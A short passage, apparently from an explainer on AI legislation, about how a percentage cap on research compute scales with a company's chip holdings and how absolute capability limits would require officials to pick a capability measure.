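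A percentage cap lets a company do more research whenever it buys more chips. Under a hypothetical 25% cap, a company with one million chips could use 250,000 for research, and a company with two million could use 500,000. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill could also lead to absolute limits on how far or how fast capabilities advance, which the government would adjust over time. To set those limits, officials would again have to choose a measure of capability.
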